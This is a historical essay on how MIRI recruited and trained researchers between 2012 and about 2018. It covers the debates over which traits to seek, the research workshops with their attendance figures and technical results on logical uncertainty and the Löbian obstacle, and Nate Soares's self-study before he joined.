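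Several of the reasons assume a team that holds dangerous secrets. A group that published theorems would worry less about an employee leaving for Google. MIRI published much more of its research from 2013, but it still wanted committed people, for a different reason that it discovered in its workshops.

Wei Dai, the decision theorist who doubted MIRI's philosophy, saw a conflict between two qualities on the list, rationality and altruism. He argued that a highly rational person would be very uncertain about morality and might not come across as altruistic. Such a person would probably also think AI risk was the best thing to work on, but would be ready to drop it if the evidence changed. Dai thought MIRI should choose the more rational candidate over the more altruistic one. Another reader replied that a large enough difference in altruism should outweigh a small difference in rationality.

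### Mathematicians, with an exception for programmers

Muehlhauser said that MIRI was looking for great mathematicians and not yet for great programmers. He first wrote that formalising its problems would probably require new "fundamental" mathematics, but dropped "fundamental" after a reader doubted that it would take anything as basic as a new category theory. Much of the work was closer to theoretical computer science, with an unusual amount of logic, than to what most mathematicians do.

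MIRI made at least one exception in 2016, when it asked for experience with functional programming in *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference*. Functional programs are built from mathematical functions, and MIRI preferred people who knew languages such as Agda, Coq or Lean, which can also express and check proofs. The first task was to implement a strongly typed programming language inside that same language. This programming job was still part of MIRI's work on self-reference, because MIRI hoped it would help it understand systems that prove theorems about other systems like themselves.

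Muehlhauser set the standard for mathematical skill at "probably" the level of a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Readers of *Building toward a Friendly AI team* asked why. One, who had won a medal in an international science olympiad, remembered the questions as fairly easy. The reader said that many able students never enter such contests, and that good teachers and keen parents help those who do. The reader also said that a medal does not make anyone altruistic, and mentioned two former teammates who were studying medicine "to make money".

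Muehlhauser replied that he meant a level of ability, not a medal. Paul Christiano, who had a silver medal and considered himself a very marginal winner, agreed that most people at that level had no medal and that some medallists were below it. But he thought contest results gave fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. For this reason, SPARC, the camp for mathematically talented students, relied heavily on contest results in its admissions.

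Another reader objected to asking people to get in touch if they had done well in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, because many strong performers would put their score down to luck and never write. The reader thought MIRI should invite everyone who was interested to write and then judge them itself. A young mathematician suggested accepting mathematicians of more ordinary ability who had the other traits, arguing that a new theory needs a few people with original ideas and many who can develop them.

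Contest problems are precise and have already been solved. Doing well on them is therefore useful evidence that a person could help once MIRI had a precise question, but weak evidence that the person could find one.

### Youth

MIRI also wanted young recruits. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, another June 2012 post, Muehlhauser gave three reasons: young people are more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, less entrenched in careers and competition for status, and better at inventing new mathematics, because mental ability declines with age. If it had the money, the institute would sponsor events such as the Mathematical Olympiad and a programming contest for high-school students. It would build a network of mathematically able people who could talk to promising students and refer those who were interested to someone else. It would also write up its open problems attractively enough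 that students who did not care about AI risk might want to work on them.

The third reason, that mathematicians do their best work young, is the most doubtful. Many people believe it, but it is disputed. In the discussion of olympiads, one participant argued that original research predicted ability better than any contest. Another replied that few young people have done any, and that a student's project often owes a lot to the supervisor who chose the problem and planned the steps. A sceptic pointed out that recruits whose main achievement was a contest would need another five to ten years to learn enough for basic research. The reply was that MIRI could use those years to interest them in rationality and existential risk. That is a fair defence of meeting people early, but it relies on their openness. It does little to support the argument about mental decline, since the recruits would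 be close to 30 before they were ready to do the work.

In its review of 2013, MIRI described its workshop participants as very bright but almost all under 30, with few publications. Of the 35 researchers who attended, 15 had a PhD and three held a university post at assistant professor level or above. Muehlhauser now wanted more experienced people, who would know related results and mathematical tools, have better research tactics and be used to writing for peer review.

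### Philosophical skill and the place of philosophers

The most unusual trait on MIRI's list was the ability to turn a confused question into a precise one. In October 2016, Jessica Taylor of MIRI described the ideal MIRI researcher as someone who can think about a difficult philosophical problem, break off part of it and state that part mathematically. Her example was logical uncertainty, where researchers had started with a vague question about how to reason well about unproven mathematical statements. They turned some of their thoughts into exact requirements, proved that some combinations of these could be met and others could not, and eventually found a single method that met many of them.

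Soares added that the ideal researcher has their own view of what an aligned AI would require, one that survives scrutiny. Such a person chooses problems because they help solve the whole alignment problem, instead of just working on whatever looks interesting.

Nobody had a reliable way to teach this. Muehlhauser knew of formal epistemology, an academic field that turns questions about knowledge into mathematics, but he could not find a standard course or textbook to recommend. Years later, a commenter on *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* wrote that MIRI still did not know how to produce new theoretical researchers efficiently. The commenter attributed this to the research being "preparadigmatic", meaning that the field had not yet settled on its basic questions and methods.

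In 2012, Dai noticed that MIRI appeared to want one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, and a team of mathematicians around him. Dai asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes, and thought MIRI should not build the team at all unless it could find a second philosophical thinker. Another commenter on the 2012 post accused the institute's leaders of nearly equating elite mathematical ability with philosophical ability. A third thought that studying mathematics and science would improve someone who already had philosophical talent, but would turn anyone else into a mathematician or scientist.

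A later critic on Less Wrong complained that MIRI had no interest in people who were good at philosophy, and so could neither avoid the ethical questions in AI safety nor say anything useful about them. A defender of MIRI with a background in philosophy replied that researchers who write an intuition down formally can see whether it is coherent, and that computer scientists find a formal problem easier to take up. The defender used "mathematics" broadly to mean concise and precise thinking, including a lot of good philosophy. The defender also said that researchers would sometimes have to step back from the mathematics, as Yudkowsky had when he questioned whether AIXI, the formal model of a perfect reward-seeker, captured what intelligence is. The critic answered that people need some grasp of the concepts before they can tell whether a formal investigation is worth starting.

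The reply shows that MIRI's supporters valued philosophical thinking, but it does not address Dai's wish for more than one person who could do it at Yudkowsky's level. Of the 15 workshop participants with a PhD in 2013, nine had it in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and only one in philosophy, jointly with computer science.

### Why personal concern about AI mattered

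MIRI did not seem to need researchers who cared about AI. Muehlhauser found earlier academic work on every open problem Yudkowsky had described, such as the work of Howard and McAfee on cooperating programs. Computer scientists had studied "adjustable autonomy", in which a machine does not act entirely on its own, and Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed self-improving programs that rewrite their code only after proving that the change is useful. MIRI concluded that its researchers could present many of their problems without mentioning Friendly AI, and sometimes without mentioning AI at all. A logician could work on the Löbian obstacle simply because it was interesting.

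People thinking explicitly about Friendly AI made by far the most progress. Muehlhauser said this was because motivation affects which part of a problem people choose. Someone who wants a result for a mathematics journal can work on a question very close to MIRI's and produce nothing MIRI can use. The workshops had introduced many people to the problems but had led to less independent work than he had hoped.

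His explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The review names Yudkowsky, Christiano and Fallenstein as people who were already familiar with the problems before the workshop tutorials. Their greater experience could explain much of the difference. MIRI also decided what counted as progress, and would naturally see more progress in the work of people who shared its view of the problem.

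### The strategy conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and now head of the AI company Anthropic. The edited 62-page transcript is on Open Philanthropy's website.

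Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI was engaging the right community. Muehlhauser said that technical research attracted "higher-g thinkers", people of higher general intelligence, more easily than strategy research did. He wanted the smartest people in the world to work on the technical problems and then also think about strategy. He was starting a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence* that would include workshop participants. Steinhardt thought Muehlhauser's view was oversimplified, because people have different skills and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

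They then discussed what Yudkowsky had that academics lacked. He could not describe it well enough to teach it, but he thought it was a rare combination of abilities. Everyone agreed that one was cause neutrality, or choosing what to work on by how much it matters. Yudkowsky guessed there were about five others, and the first he named was the habit of attacking one's own ideas. Computer security experts invent a system and then try to break it, but people who proposed designs for Friendly AI hardly ever asked how their designs would fail. He had rejected about ten of his own designs before *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which he later considered bad too.

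He also wanted people to think about Friendly AI as carefully as they thought about any other scientific problem. Yudkowsky had made a similar demand in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, where he criticised people who would see nothing odd in an AI researcher talking about psychic powers or reincarnation, as though that were separate from the research. He would answer anyone who objected that Newton was a Christian by saying that Newton had an easier problem.

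The visitors were not convinced that these abilities were rare. Steinhardt's academic adviser, for example, often told him off for not criticising his own ideas enough. Karnofsky considered such self-criticism standard in any established field, and thought people said foolish things about Friendly AI because they had not taken it seriously or thought about it for long. He expected the other obstacles to disappear if MIRI could interest good academics in the problem. Amodei objected that Yudkowsky's argument was circular, because all its examples came from Friendly AI, whose importance was part of what they were discussing.

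Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He said he had not been especially self-critical, but had assumed the problem was very hard and so expected his first ideas to be wrong. He had no firm theory of why other people failed, and trusted what he had observed more than any explanation of it. He would believe someone had the skill when he saw it, and he thought Benja Fallenstein, who had spent many weeks on the problems, might be acquiring it. Steinhardt advised him not to judge newcomers by their proposals for at least their first 100 hours. He said MIRI should look at their general skills instead, just as nobody should judge Yudkowsky by how well he could implement a machine learning algorithm.

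Karnofsky saw two sources of more researchers, mathematicians and academics in Steinhardt's field, and preferred the second. He thought the problem was too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had trained, and that it needed a large and varied academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would find that more attractive if he could imagine how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without anyone learning to build an unsafe one five years earlier. The disagreement confused Muehlhauser because he already spent much of his time trying to engage academics, though perhaps they differed only about which ones. Steinhardt described the choice as "mathematicians vs. others", and Muehlhauser said he would love to discuss it. But the conversation moved on to secrecy and government, and the five never discussed the question fully.

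Amodei and Steinhardt disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to present problems to academics. According to a summary that MIRI published with everyone's approval, Amodei and Steinhardt thought a plain English description was enough, since academics are trained to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky wrote that he treasured "such miracles" when someone could perform them, but would not rely on them. He thought MIRI had to do 50% or 80% of the work on a problem before it could hand the rest to anyone else.

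The kind of researcher MIRI wanted affected which problems it offered. Yudkowsky said the Löbian obstacle might turn out not to be an obstacle to AI at all. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to start working on, and he had found very few problems like that. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI could learn what people want, which was harder to state exactly. MIRI led with the Löbian obstacle, which was likely to attract people who already enjoyed logic and put off people with Steinhardt's interests.

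### Cultural distance and Yudkowsky's essays

Steinhardt and Muehlhauser talked again in January 2014, and MIRI (2014) published a summary. Muehlhauser blamed academics' lack of interest largely on "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar arguments they would have to follow before MIRI's conclusions made sense. Researchers would tell him advanced AI was 300 years away, then admit they had never looked into it.

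Steinhardt thought differences in culture and communication were perhaps the bigger problem. He suggested that MIRI start from what academics already accepted, that badly engineered systems cause harm and that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems. Among the first things he saw on MIRI's website were claims he disagreed with, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. He considered AI safety very important even though he didn't accept those claims. He also thought researchers would respond better to a clear next problem than to an argument about the distant future.

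Muehlhauser had already drafted an article along these lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs". He agreed that the approach would appeal to more researchers. But some people worried that it would lead those researchers to do almost worthless work, and Muehlhauser doubted that it would bring them to the problems Yudkowsky considered useful. Steinhardt could not help with decision theory because he thought it was unlikely to be relevant.

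Yudkowsky started writing his essays after years of failing to get other people involved, having decided that readers needed the basics before they could follow the advanced arguments. A recruit who knew the essays already understood why MIRI thought its problems mattered. Steinhardt accepted that they had brought many people to Less Wrong, but thought they were better at winning converts to a view than at explaining it. Sceptical and capable people, whom MIRI most needed, did not necessarily want to be converted. Steinhardt would also have disagreed with Yudkowsky about what counted as clarity. Yudkowsky had told Muehlhauser that he meant a reader of his essays would feel the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics "in their bones".

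MIRI's experience partly supported Steinhardt's view. When Muehlhauser talked to top researchers, perhaps their most common complaint was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or was so unclear that it took a lot of effort to understand. MIRI also risked mistaking agreement for ability. Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky in October that he seemed to rate people by whether they accepted things he considered obvious. Yudkowsky said he could understand why it looked that way from outside.

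### What MIRI tested

MIRI tested mathematical ability most directly. In February 2014 it advertised for "math researchers" but told anyone interested to apply to a workshop instead of for the job (MIRI 2014). It had received 227 serious workshop applications between June and December 2013. By the end of that year it had processed 180 of them and considered 60 promising, and 23 of those people had already attended. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI, so the process reached beyond its own circle.

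At a workshop, MIRI could see whether people made progress on its problems and whether they treated them as problems in AI. It learned less about whether they could find new problems, because it usually prepared the questions in advance. The decision theory workshop of September 2013 was a partial exception, since participants spent some of their time trying to come up with well-posed problems.

Writing ability was another trait MIRI could check easily. In the October 2016 session, Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, said MIRI was prioritizing researchers who could "write well and quickly". Soares said elsewhere in the session that the staff had spent too much time that year writing up results and proposals, and could have written less and worked faster on the writing they did.

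MIRI relied mostly on impressions for the other traits. The 2012 plan's only test of altruism or trustworthiness was the three-month trial, and Yudkowsky judged how self-critical people were by how they talked about Friendly AI. MIRI could not compare younger researchers with older ones, because hardly any older ones had come to its workshops.

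## How the research workshops worked

MIRI ran 26 research workshops between April 2013 and July 2018. The first were long sessions in which regulars and newcomers worked on the same problems. MIRI gradually replaced them with shorter meetings, each for a particular kind of guest. The table is based on the dates and participant lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops*.

| Date | Format | Attendance | Mainly for |
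|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Three-week workshop | 12 | Anyone MIRI could gather who might help |
| July–December 2013 | Four one-week workshops | 8, 11, 11, 13 | People with strong mathematics, new and returning |
| May 2014 | Nine-day workshop | 9 | Veterans of earlier workshops |
| May–August 2015 | Six three-day introductory workshops | 9, then 11 at each | Newcomers from various technical fields |
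| April 2016 | Three-day workshop on type theory and formal verification | 8 | Specialists |
| May–June 2016 | Four colloquium workshops of one or two days | 20, 14, 20, 20 | Researchers with other approaches to AI safety |
| August and November 2016 | Two three-day workshops on agent foundations | 9, 13 | Veterans |
| August 2016–April 2017 | Four machine learning workshops of two or three days | 11, 8, 10, 17 | People with machine learning backgrounds |
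| March 2017 | Weekend on agent foundations | 11 | Technical people new to MIRI |
| November 2017 and July 2018 | Two weekends on approaches to alignment | 10, 13 | Researchers, then interns, from different groups |

One copy of MIRI's *Research Workshops* gives the attendance at the 2016 colloquium but repeats the July participants under April 2013 and the November participants under April 2017. The April 2013 list is easy to check because MIRI (2013) named the 12 people it expected to attend a month before the workshop.

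### The first workshops

The model for the workshops came from an experiment in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Christiano and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz, spent a week studying how a formal system can reason about itself. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The four avoided this limit by replacing truth with probability, so that a system could describe its own degrees of belief almost exactly. They hoped that a similar approach would overcome the Löbian obstacle.

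A week with four people had produced a substantial result, so in April 2013 MIRI brought together as many people as it could to work on as many problems as they could. It wanted to find out quickly which problems were tractable and which people were most likely to help. MIRI planned for all 12 to work together for nine days and for the original four to continue alone for almost two more weeks, but five people stayed for the full three weeks. MIRI saw the most progress on the new work on truth and probability, cooperation between programs, and an approach by Fallenstein to the Löbian obstacle.

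The other four workshops of 2013 lasted a week each and had narrower topics.

### Applications and selection

From June 2013, anyone could apply online, though MIRI asked for a strong background in mathematics. In its announcement of the September workshop, MIRI (2013) urged people to apply even if they could not make the dates, because it would tell applicants about later workshops long before it announced them publicly. The announcement, dated two months before the workshop, already lists all 11 participants. Unless MIRI added names later, anyone who applied after reading it was in effect applying for a later workshop.

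MIRI first discarded spam and applications from people it considered clearly incapable of mathematical research. It gave the example of someone who would love to come to America to learn algebra. The remaining applications went through the stages below.

| Stage, June to December 2013 | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious applications | 227 | |
| Processed by the end of the year | 180 | 79% of applications |
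| Judged promising | 60 | 33% of those processed |
| Attended a workshop in 2013 | 23 | 38% of those judged promising |

MIRI hired two people from the 2013 workshops, Soares and Fallenstein. Dividing those two hires by the 227 applicants would not give an accurate hiring rate. Fallenstein first attended in April 2013, two months before the application form existed, so at most one of the two applied through it. MIRI had not yet processed 47 of the applications, and 37 of the promising applicants had not yet come to a workshop. Applicants had asked to attend a workshop, and some may not have wanted a job.

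Counting each name once, 35 people filled the 55 places at the five workshops, which matches the total MIRI reported. Of these, 21 came only once. Apart from Yudkowsky, 34 people could in principle have been hired. Two of them (6%) were working for MIRI by the following spring, and three more (Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch) joined in 2015, bringing the total to 15%.

Four of those five hires had attended the April workshop. The fifth, Soares, first came after the form opened. This is weak evidence that MIRI found most of its early staff through people it already knew, since the numbers are tiny and the April group had more time to get to know MIRI. The form did bring in strangers. Between July and December, 23 people attended for the first time and 23 applicants attended, so the newcomers probably all came through the form.

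Only 9% of the 35 participants were women, and 9% held a faculty post. Graduate students and independent researchers could arrange a week in Berkeley more easily than professors with classes to teach, so the format may have contributed to the shortage of experienced people that MIRI complained about.

Location also affected who attended. The November workshop, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, was the first held outside Berkeley. Nine of its 11 participants worked at European institutions, including all six newcomers.

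### From tutorials to research

Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems the group would work on, which left five or six days for research in a one-week workshop. Seven visitors came only for the first day, including the philosopher and logician Hannes Leitgeb and the mathematician Nik Weaver. MIRI estimated that the tutorials introduced about 35 people to problems they had not known well.

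Preparing a problem for outsiders took a lot of researchers' time, about two months for MIRI's paper on "tiling agents", which are programs that build successors similar to themselves. Yudkowsky brought a draft to the April workshop and rewrote much of it because of the progress people made there. MIRI later tried a less time-consuming method, in which Yudkowsky posted rough thoughts on a problem in a Facebook group and Rob Bensinger and others turned them into clear posts for Less Wrong.

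The July workshop is a good example of what a group could do in a week. Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, brought a paper on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and the group spent about a day going through it. One weakness was that his method could never give a general rule a probability close to 1, however many examples supported it. Even if millions of even numbers were each found to be the sum of two primes, the method would still leave a fixed amount of doubt about whether all of them are. An obvious improvement would be to require the probability of every true rule of this kind to approach 1.

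Will Sawin of Princeton proved that, with this improvement, a reasoner would gain confidence in simple rules but become certain that some true statements were false. Logicians call these rules Π1 statements, meaning statements that every number has some property a computer can check. The next level up, Π2, includes statements such as "for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes", which require a search for each number. Sawin showed that if a computer can approximate a coherent set of probabilities, and these give probability 1 to every true Π1 statement, they must give probability 0 to some true Π2 statements.

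MIRI thought the July workshop made less progress per day than the April one. That may be right, but Sawin's theorem saved people from spending months on an attractive idea that could not work as they hoped.

### The December 2013 workshop

MIRI announced the last workshop of the year almost five months ahead. Thirteen people worked for a week on two themes, probability in mathematics and Löb's theorem. Six were new to MIRI workshops, including Soares and John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside. Weaver came for the first day and gave a tutorial on his paper responding to MIRI's work on tiling agents.

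Participants in the December workshop wrote up their results during the week and in the days just after it, whereas results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, a Less Wrong post by Fallenstein, introduced seven short reports and invited readers to discuss them. Baez wrote two posts about the workshop on his own blog. The posts reached people outside MIRI's usual audience, such as the engineering blogger who wrote *Logic, Probability, Reflection, and more* (2014) and knew Baez from the mathematical physics column he had been writing online since the early 1990s.

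#### The 90% problem

Christiano brought the problem for the first theme. Suppose someone learns that a property holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰, and is then asked whether an arbitrary number in that range has it. The sensible answer is a probability of 0.9, but Demski's method gave about 0.5.

The method builds a theory by drawing sentences at random, with simple sentences more likely to come up early, and rejecting any that contradict those already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that it ends up in the theory. If a number has a short description, the sentence about it tends to come up early, before the 90% rule forces an answer, and the method is then equally likely to draw the sentence or its negation.

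Hahn (2013) wrote up this work in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*. A reader thought Hahn had simply made a mistake in how the method took account of new information, and used a smaller example to show it. Exactly one of three statements, *a*, *b* and *c*, is true, so by symmetry each should have probability 1/3. But if the method assumes from the start that exactly one is true and decides *a* first, it gives *a* probability 1/2 and *b* and *c* 1/4 each. The reader suggested choosing at random whether each statement is true, without assuming the rule, and then discarding the combinations that break it.

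Hahn apologised and said there could well be something wrong with the report, because he had written it in a rush. He then changed the example so that the problem remained even after the reader's correction. In the new version, the rule itself is one of the sentences that the method can draw, and *a* and the rule are simple while *b* and *c* are complicated. The method usually decides *a* first, then the rule, then *b* and *c*.

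| Procedure | Probability of *a* | Probability of *b* | Probability of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw *a*, *b* and *c* freely, then discard combinations that break the rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Assume the rule, then decide *a*, *b* and *c* in that order | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Decide *a*, then the rule, then *b* and *c*, and discard cases where the rule is false | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the third procedure, *a* and the rule are each true half the time, independently of each other, so discarding the cases where the rule is false leaves the probability of *a* at 1/2. The reader had found a weakness in the report but had not solved Christiano's problem.

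Another participant in the discussion found the new example clarifying but was not sure how much it mattered. A simple pattern, such as "every number not divisible by 10 has the property", would get far more weight than theories that decided the numbers one at a time. Hahn asked what would happen if the data were effectively random, with no simple pattern.

#### Theories that trust weaker theories

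The second theme was the Löbian obstacle. A program can get around it by building a successor that uses a slightly weaker theory, which the program can trust, and the successor can do the same. But the theories may eventually become too weak to be useful, or run out altogether. One of Fallenstein's reports described an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent.

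A critic in the discussion of *Results from MIRI's December workshop* argued that such a sequence of theories was pointless if a computer could generate it, because the first theory could already prove everything the later ones could. Fallenstein agreed that the first theory was the strongest but did not see why this made the others useless. Adding to any sound theory the statement that it is consistent produces a stronger theory, so if people should never use a theory when a stronger one is available, they should never use any theory. The weaker theories were useful because a program using the first theory could build a successor that used the second, but not one that used the first.

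#### Who wrote the reports

Because the reports came out quickly, people who had not attended could question the results almost at once. But the reports were less suitable for the senior academics MIRI wanted to attract, who already complained that its work was unclear. Access also remained one-sided, and the first reader to object to the work on probability, who said he had written about the subject himself, asked how he could get the people at these workshops to read his posts.

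Only five of the 13 participants wrote reports, according to MIRI. Fallenstein wrote three, and Yudkowsky, Hahn, Soares and Nisan Stiennon wrote one each. Fallenstein and Soares, whom MIRI hired four months later, wrote four of the seven reports between them. The week had shown that both could finish work quickly, though MIRI did not say that this was why it chose them.

First-time participants gave the 2013 workshops a median satisfaction rating of 8.5 out of 10. By about the end of 2015, a workshop had become a usual step towards a research job at MIRI. Someone who did well at a workshop could work part-time on contract, in Berkeley or remotely, before MIRI considered them for a full-time post.

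### The newcomer problem

By mid-2014, MIRI had concluded that newcomers found it hard to contribute at workshops. A week at eight hours a day is 56 hours, short of the 100 that Steinhardt wanted to allow before judging anyone's proposals.

The results from 2013 partly contradict MIRI's conclusion. Sawin proved the main theorem of the July workshop, the first he attended, and two of the seven December reports came from first-time attendees, Hahn and Soares. But Sawin was working on an approach Demski had already developed, and Hahn on a problem from Christiano. The December results also built on the July and November workshops and on research that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done in between. A strong mathematician could contribute within a week if someone else supplied a precise question. Learning which questions to ask took longer, and MIRI valued that ability most.

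MIRI reserved its one 2014 workshop for veterans of earlier workshops and chose decision theory and tiling agents as the topics (MIRI, 2014). All four participants in the 2012 experiment came back. Soares counted as a veteran after only one workshop. MIRI also planned to invite individual researchers for a few days at a time to work on specific problems they already knew.

MIRI limited the workshop to veterans because of the newcomer problem. It held only one workshop to give its researchers time to write up old results and to put more effort into recruiting, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). Together, these decisions meant that nobody new could attend a MIRI research workshop for more than 16 months, from late December 2013 to early May 2015. The 37 promising applicants who had missed the 2013 workshops had nothing to attend, even though MIRI wanted to recruit faster. In the meantime,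 MIRI had planned to teach tutorials in many cities and hold one- or two-day workshops just for teaching and questions.

### Introductory workshops in 2015

MIRI went back to teaching newcomers after the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, which it expected to bring a wave of interest. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), the institute set up six summer workshops to introduce researchers to open problems and worked with CFAR on a summer fellows programme.

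Each workshop lasted three days and covered one part of the research agenda. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection. Participants discussed the open problems and began joint projects, which they could continue afterwards and write up online. Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein and LaVictoire attended all six. The first workshop had five guests and the others had seven each. No guest came twice, so 40 attended that summer, only five of whom had been to an earlier MIRI workshop. The guests came from universities and from companies such as Google and Ericsson, and one came from the Israel Defense Forces.

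The shorter format made it easier for people with jobs to come. It also favoured people who could get interested in a strange problem quickly and who would keep working on it afterwards, since three days were rarely enough to finish anything.

A program that follows fixed rules takes only one action in a given situation, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would have happened if it had acted differently. One idea was to look for an answer in the lengths of proofs about the program's behaviour. At the first workshop, Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a conjecture about this, which people later revised. Sam Eisenstat, another guest, proved both versions false. Garrabrant and Eisenstat were both new to MIRI's workshops, and their work ruled out a line of research.

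Malo Bourgon (2016) credited the summer's events with two job offers, to Garrabrant and Barasz. Barasz is not on the list for any of the six workshops and had been coming to MIRI's events since 2012, so only Garrabrant's offer can be credited to the introductory format. Four researchers spending three days at each of six workshops adds up to 72 working days, a lot of time for a research team that began the year with three people. The workshops also brought MIRI new collaborators who did not join the staff.

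### Other researchers and machine learning, 2016–2018

In 2016 MIRI held workshops for several groups. At the April workshop, eight people worked on self-reference in type theory and automated theorem provers. The work required expertise that few mathematicians have, and only two of the eight were MIRI researchers.

The Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, in May and June, was much more open. Its four workshops covered how to make AI systems transparent, make them fail safely, specify what people want from them, and design agents that take account of their own effects on the world. Participants came from universities, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the research arms of Google and IBM. MIRI wanted people with different approaches to meet and perhaps work together. It invited people less for their talent in its kind of mathematics than for what they already had to say about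 AI safety.

MIRI then started a series of workshops on machine learning. Bourgon had reported little progress in 2015 on two parts of the agenda: making AI systems accept correction and teaching them human values. MIRI planned to do more on both in "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", a new research programme led by Taylor. The workshops took problems from this programme and from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and others. Participants looked for long-term safety problems that they could model in existing systems. One topic was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone tries to maximise it. The group wanted a formal model of the law that could help them design systems that pursue a goal less aggressively.

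The new subject at first drew mostly returning guests. Of the eight guests at the first machine learning workshop, in August 2016, Christiano and Cameron Freer had attended in 2013 and three others had come to the introductory workshops of 2015. Of the 14 guests at the fourth, in April 2017, 12 do not appear on any earlier list of named participants. A grant from the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* paid part of that workshop's cost.

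MIRI continued to hold workshops for veterans, but its own staff came to make up most of the participants. In May 2014 three of the nine participants worked for MIRI, including Fallenstein and Soares, who had just joined. By August 2016 MIRI had hired many of the people it used to invite, and seven of the nine participants were staff. In March 2017 it held another weekend workshop on agent foundations for technical people who had not worked with it much before.

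The last two workshops brought together people who already worked on alignment in different ways. In November 2017, ten researchers, including Christiano and Wei Dai, spent a weekend discussing how MIRI's agenda related to Christiano's, whose disagreement with MIRI was by then well known. In July 2018, a workshop for interns brought together seven people from MIRI, five from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and one unaffiliated participant. Nearly all of them had already been selected for internships, so the workshop could do little to find new talent, but it let beginners compare two research programmes before committing to either. One of the Center's participants, Lawrence Chan, had been a guest at MIRI's machine learning workshop the year before.

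## Self-study guides, local groups and the research forum

Most workshops lasted a week or less, which was too short to teach the mathematics, so MIRI expected candidates to learn most of it on their own. It published reading lists, paid for local study groups, and later opened an online forum where candidates could post results.

### Helm's course list

Louie Helm of MIRI wrote the first reading list, *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013). He had once assumed that Friendly AI was mostly a programming problem, but by then he thought it was mostly a mathematical one. With several interns, he chose 22 subjects and looked for university courses, online courses and textbooks on them.

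The list begins with cognitive science and the psychology of human error, followed by discrete mathematics, set theory, logic and algorithms, and then probability, machine learning and AI. It ends with incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory and category theory. Helm put these four after AI because nobody had yet found a general method for building an intelligent machine, and he thought researchers would have to go back to mathematics to develop one.

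Some of his choices depended on guesses about AI systems that did not exist. He recommended functional programming because he hoped people would write the first self-modifying AIs in functional languages, which make programs easier for a machine to check. He included parallel computing because those AIs would probably be inefficient and need many processors. One reader with a computer science degree doubted that anyone yet needed more than a cursory understanding of most of the computing subjects, and would have replaced at least one with cryptography. Mathematicians have spent thousands of working years trying to prove codes secure, and the reader thought this was the closest existing parallel to proving an AI friendly. Another reader wanted the list to include game theory and social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. A third advised candidates to study something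 relevant that was not on the list, so they would bring different tools from everyone else.

The list also helped MIRI find people. Helm asked anyone who already knew most of the material to write to him or to Malo Bourgon, and said MIRI rarely heard from such people.

### Soares's eighteen weeks

Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google in Seattle, wrote the most detailed account of studying from the list. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014), he estimated that he studied for just under 500 hours between 11 August and 12 December 2013. He usually studied 30 to 40 hours a week on top of his job, but only 5 to 15 in November, when he took part in a novel-writing challenge.

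He read seven textbooks, finishing five. He did the exercises and wrote out the hard parts in his own words. When he could not solve an exercise, he left it for a while, then tried restating the problem, and finally asked for help on a mathematics website. When he finished a book, he immediately started the next and posted a review of the last on Less Wrong. He also wrote summaries of two MIRI papers.

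MIRI learned from the reviews which books were worth keeping. In his review of *Naïve Set Theory*, Soares made a "wild guess" that mathematical logic, model theory and provability theory were more important to AI research than set theory, so he thought a short introduction to set theory was enough, though he would have liked a more modern one.

MIRI invited him to the first two days of its December 2013 workshop and said he could stay longer if things went well. He stayed, and helped Benja Fallenstein find a result about tiling agents. In January 2014 he became a research associate, which then meant an unpaid collaborator, and kept his job at Google. He joined MIRI full-time on 1 April. MIRI announced that he had worked through much of the course list before the workshop and had shown there that he could contribute in several ways, including writing. Seven books cover at most a third of Helm's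 subjects, so a candidate did not have to finish the list.

The work was hard on him. His performance at Google fell from "exemplary" to "good", he lost a little weight, and he twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep. But a year after joining MIRI, he had written nine papers as main author and contributed to three more.

Soares warned readers that he was only one person and that his methods might not work for them. His case shows that a programmer who had taken just two courses in a university mathematics department could learn enough in 18 weeks to be useful to MIRI, but not how often this would happen, because people who gave up early had no reason to write about it. He also started with advantages, having been two years ahead in mathematics at school, earned a computer science degree and taught himself a functional programming language. He acknowledged that making his ability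 and drive visible to the right people had also helped.
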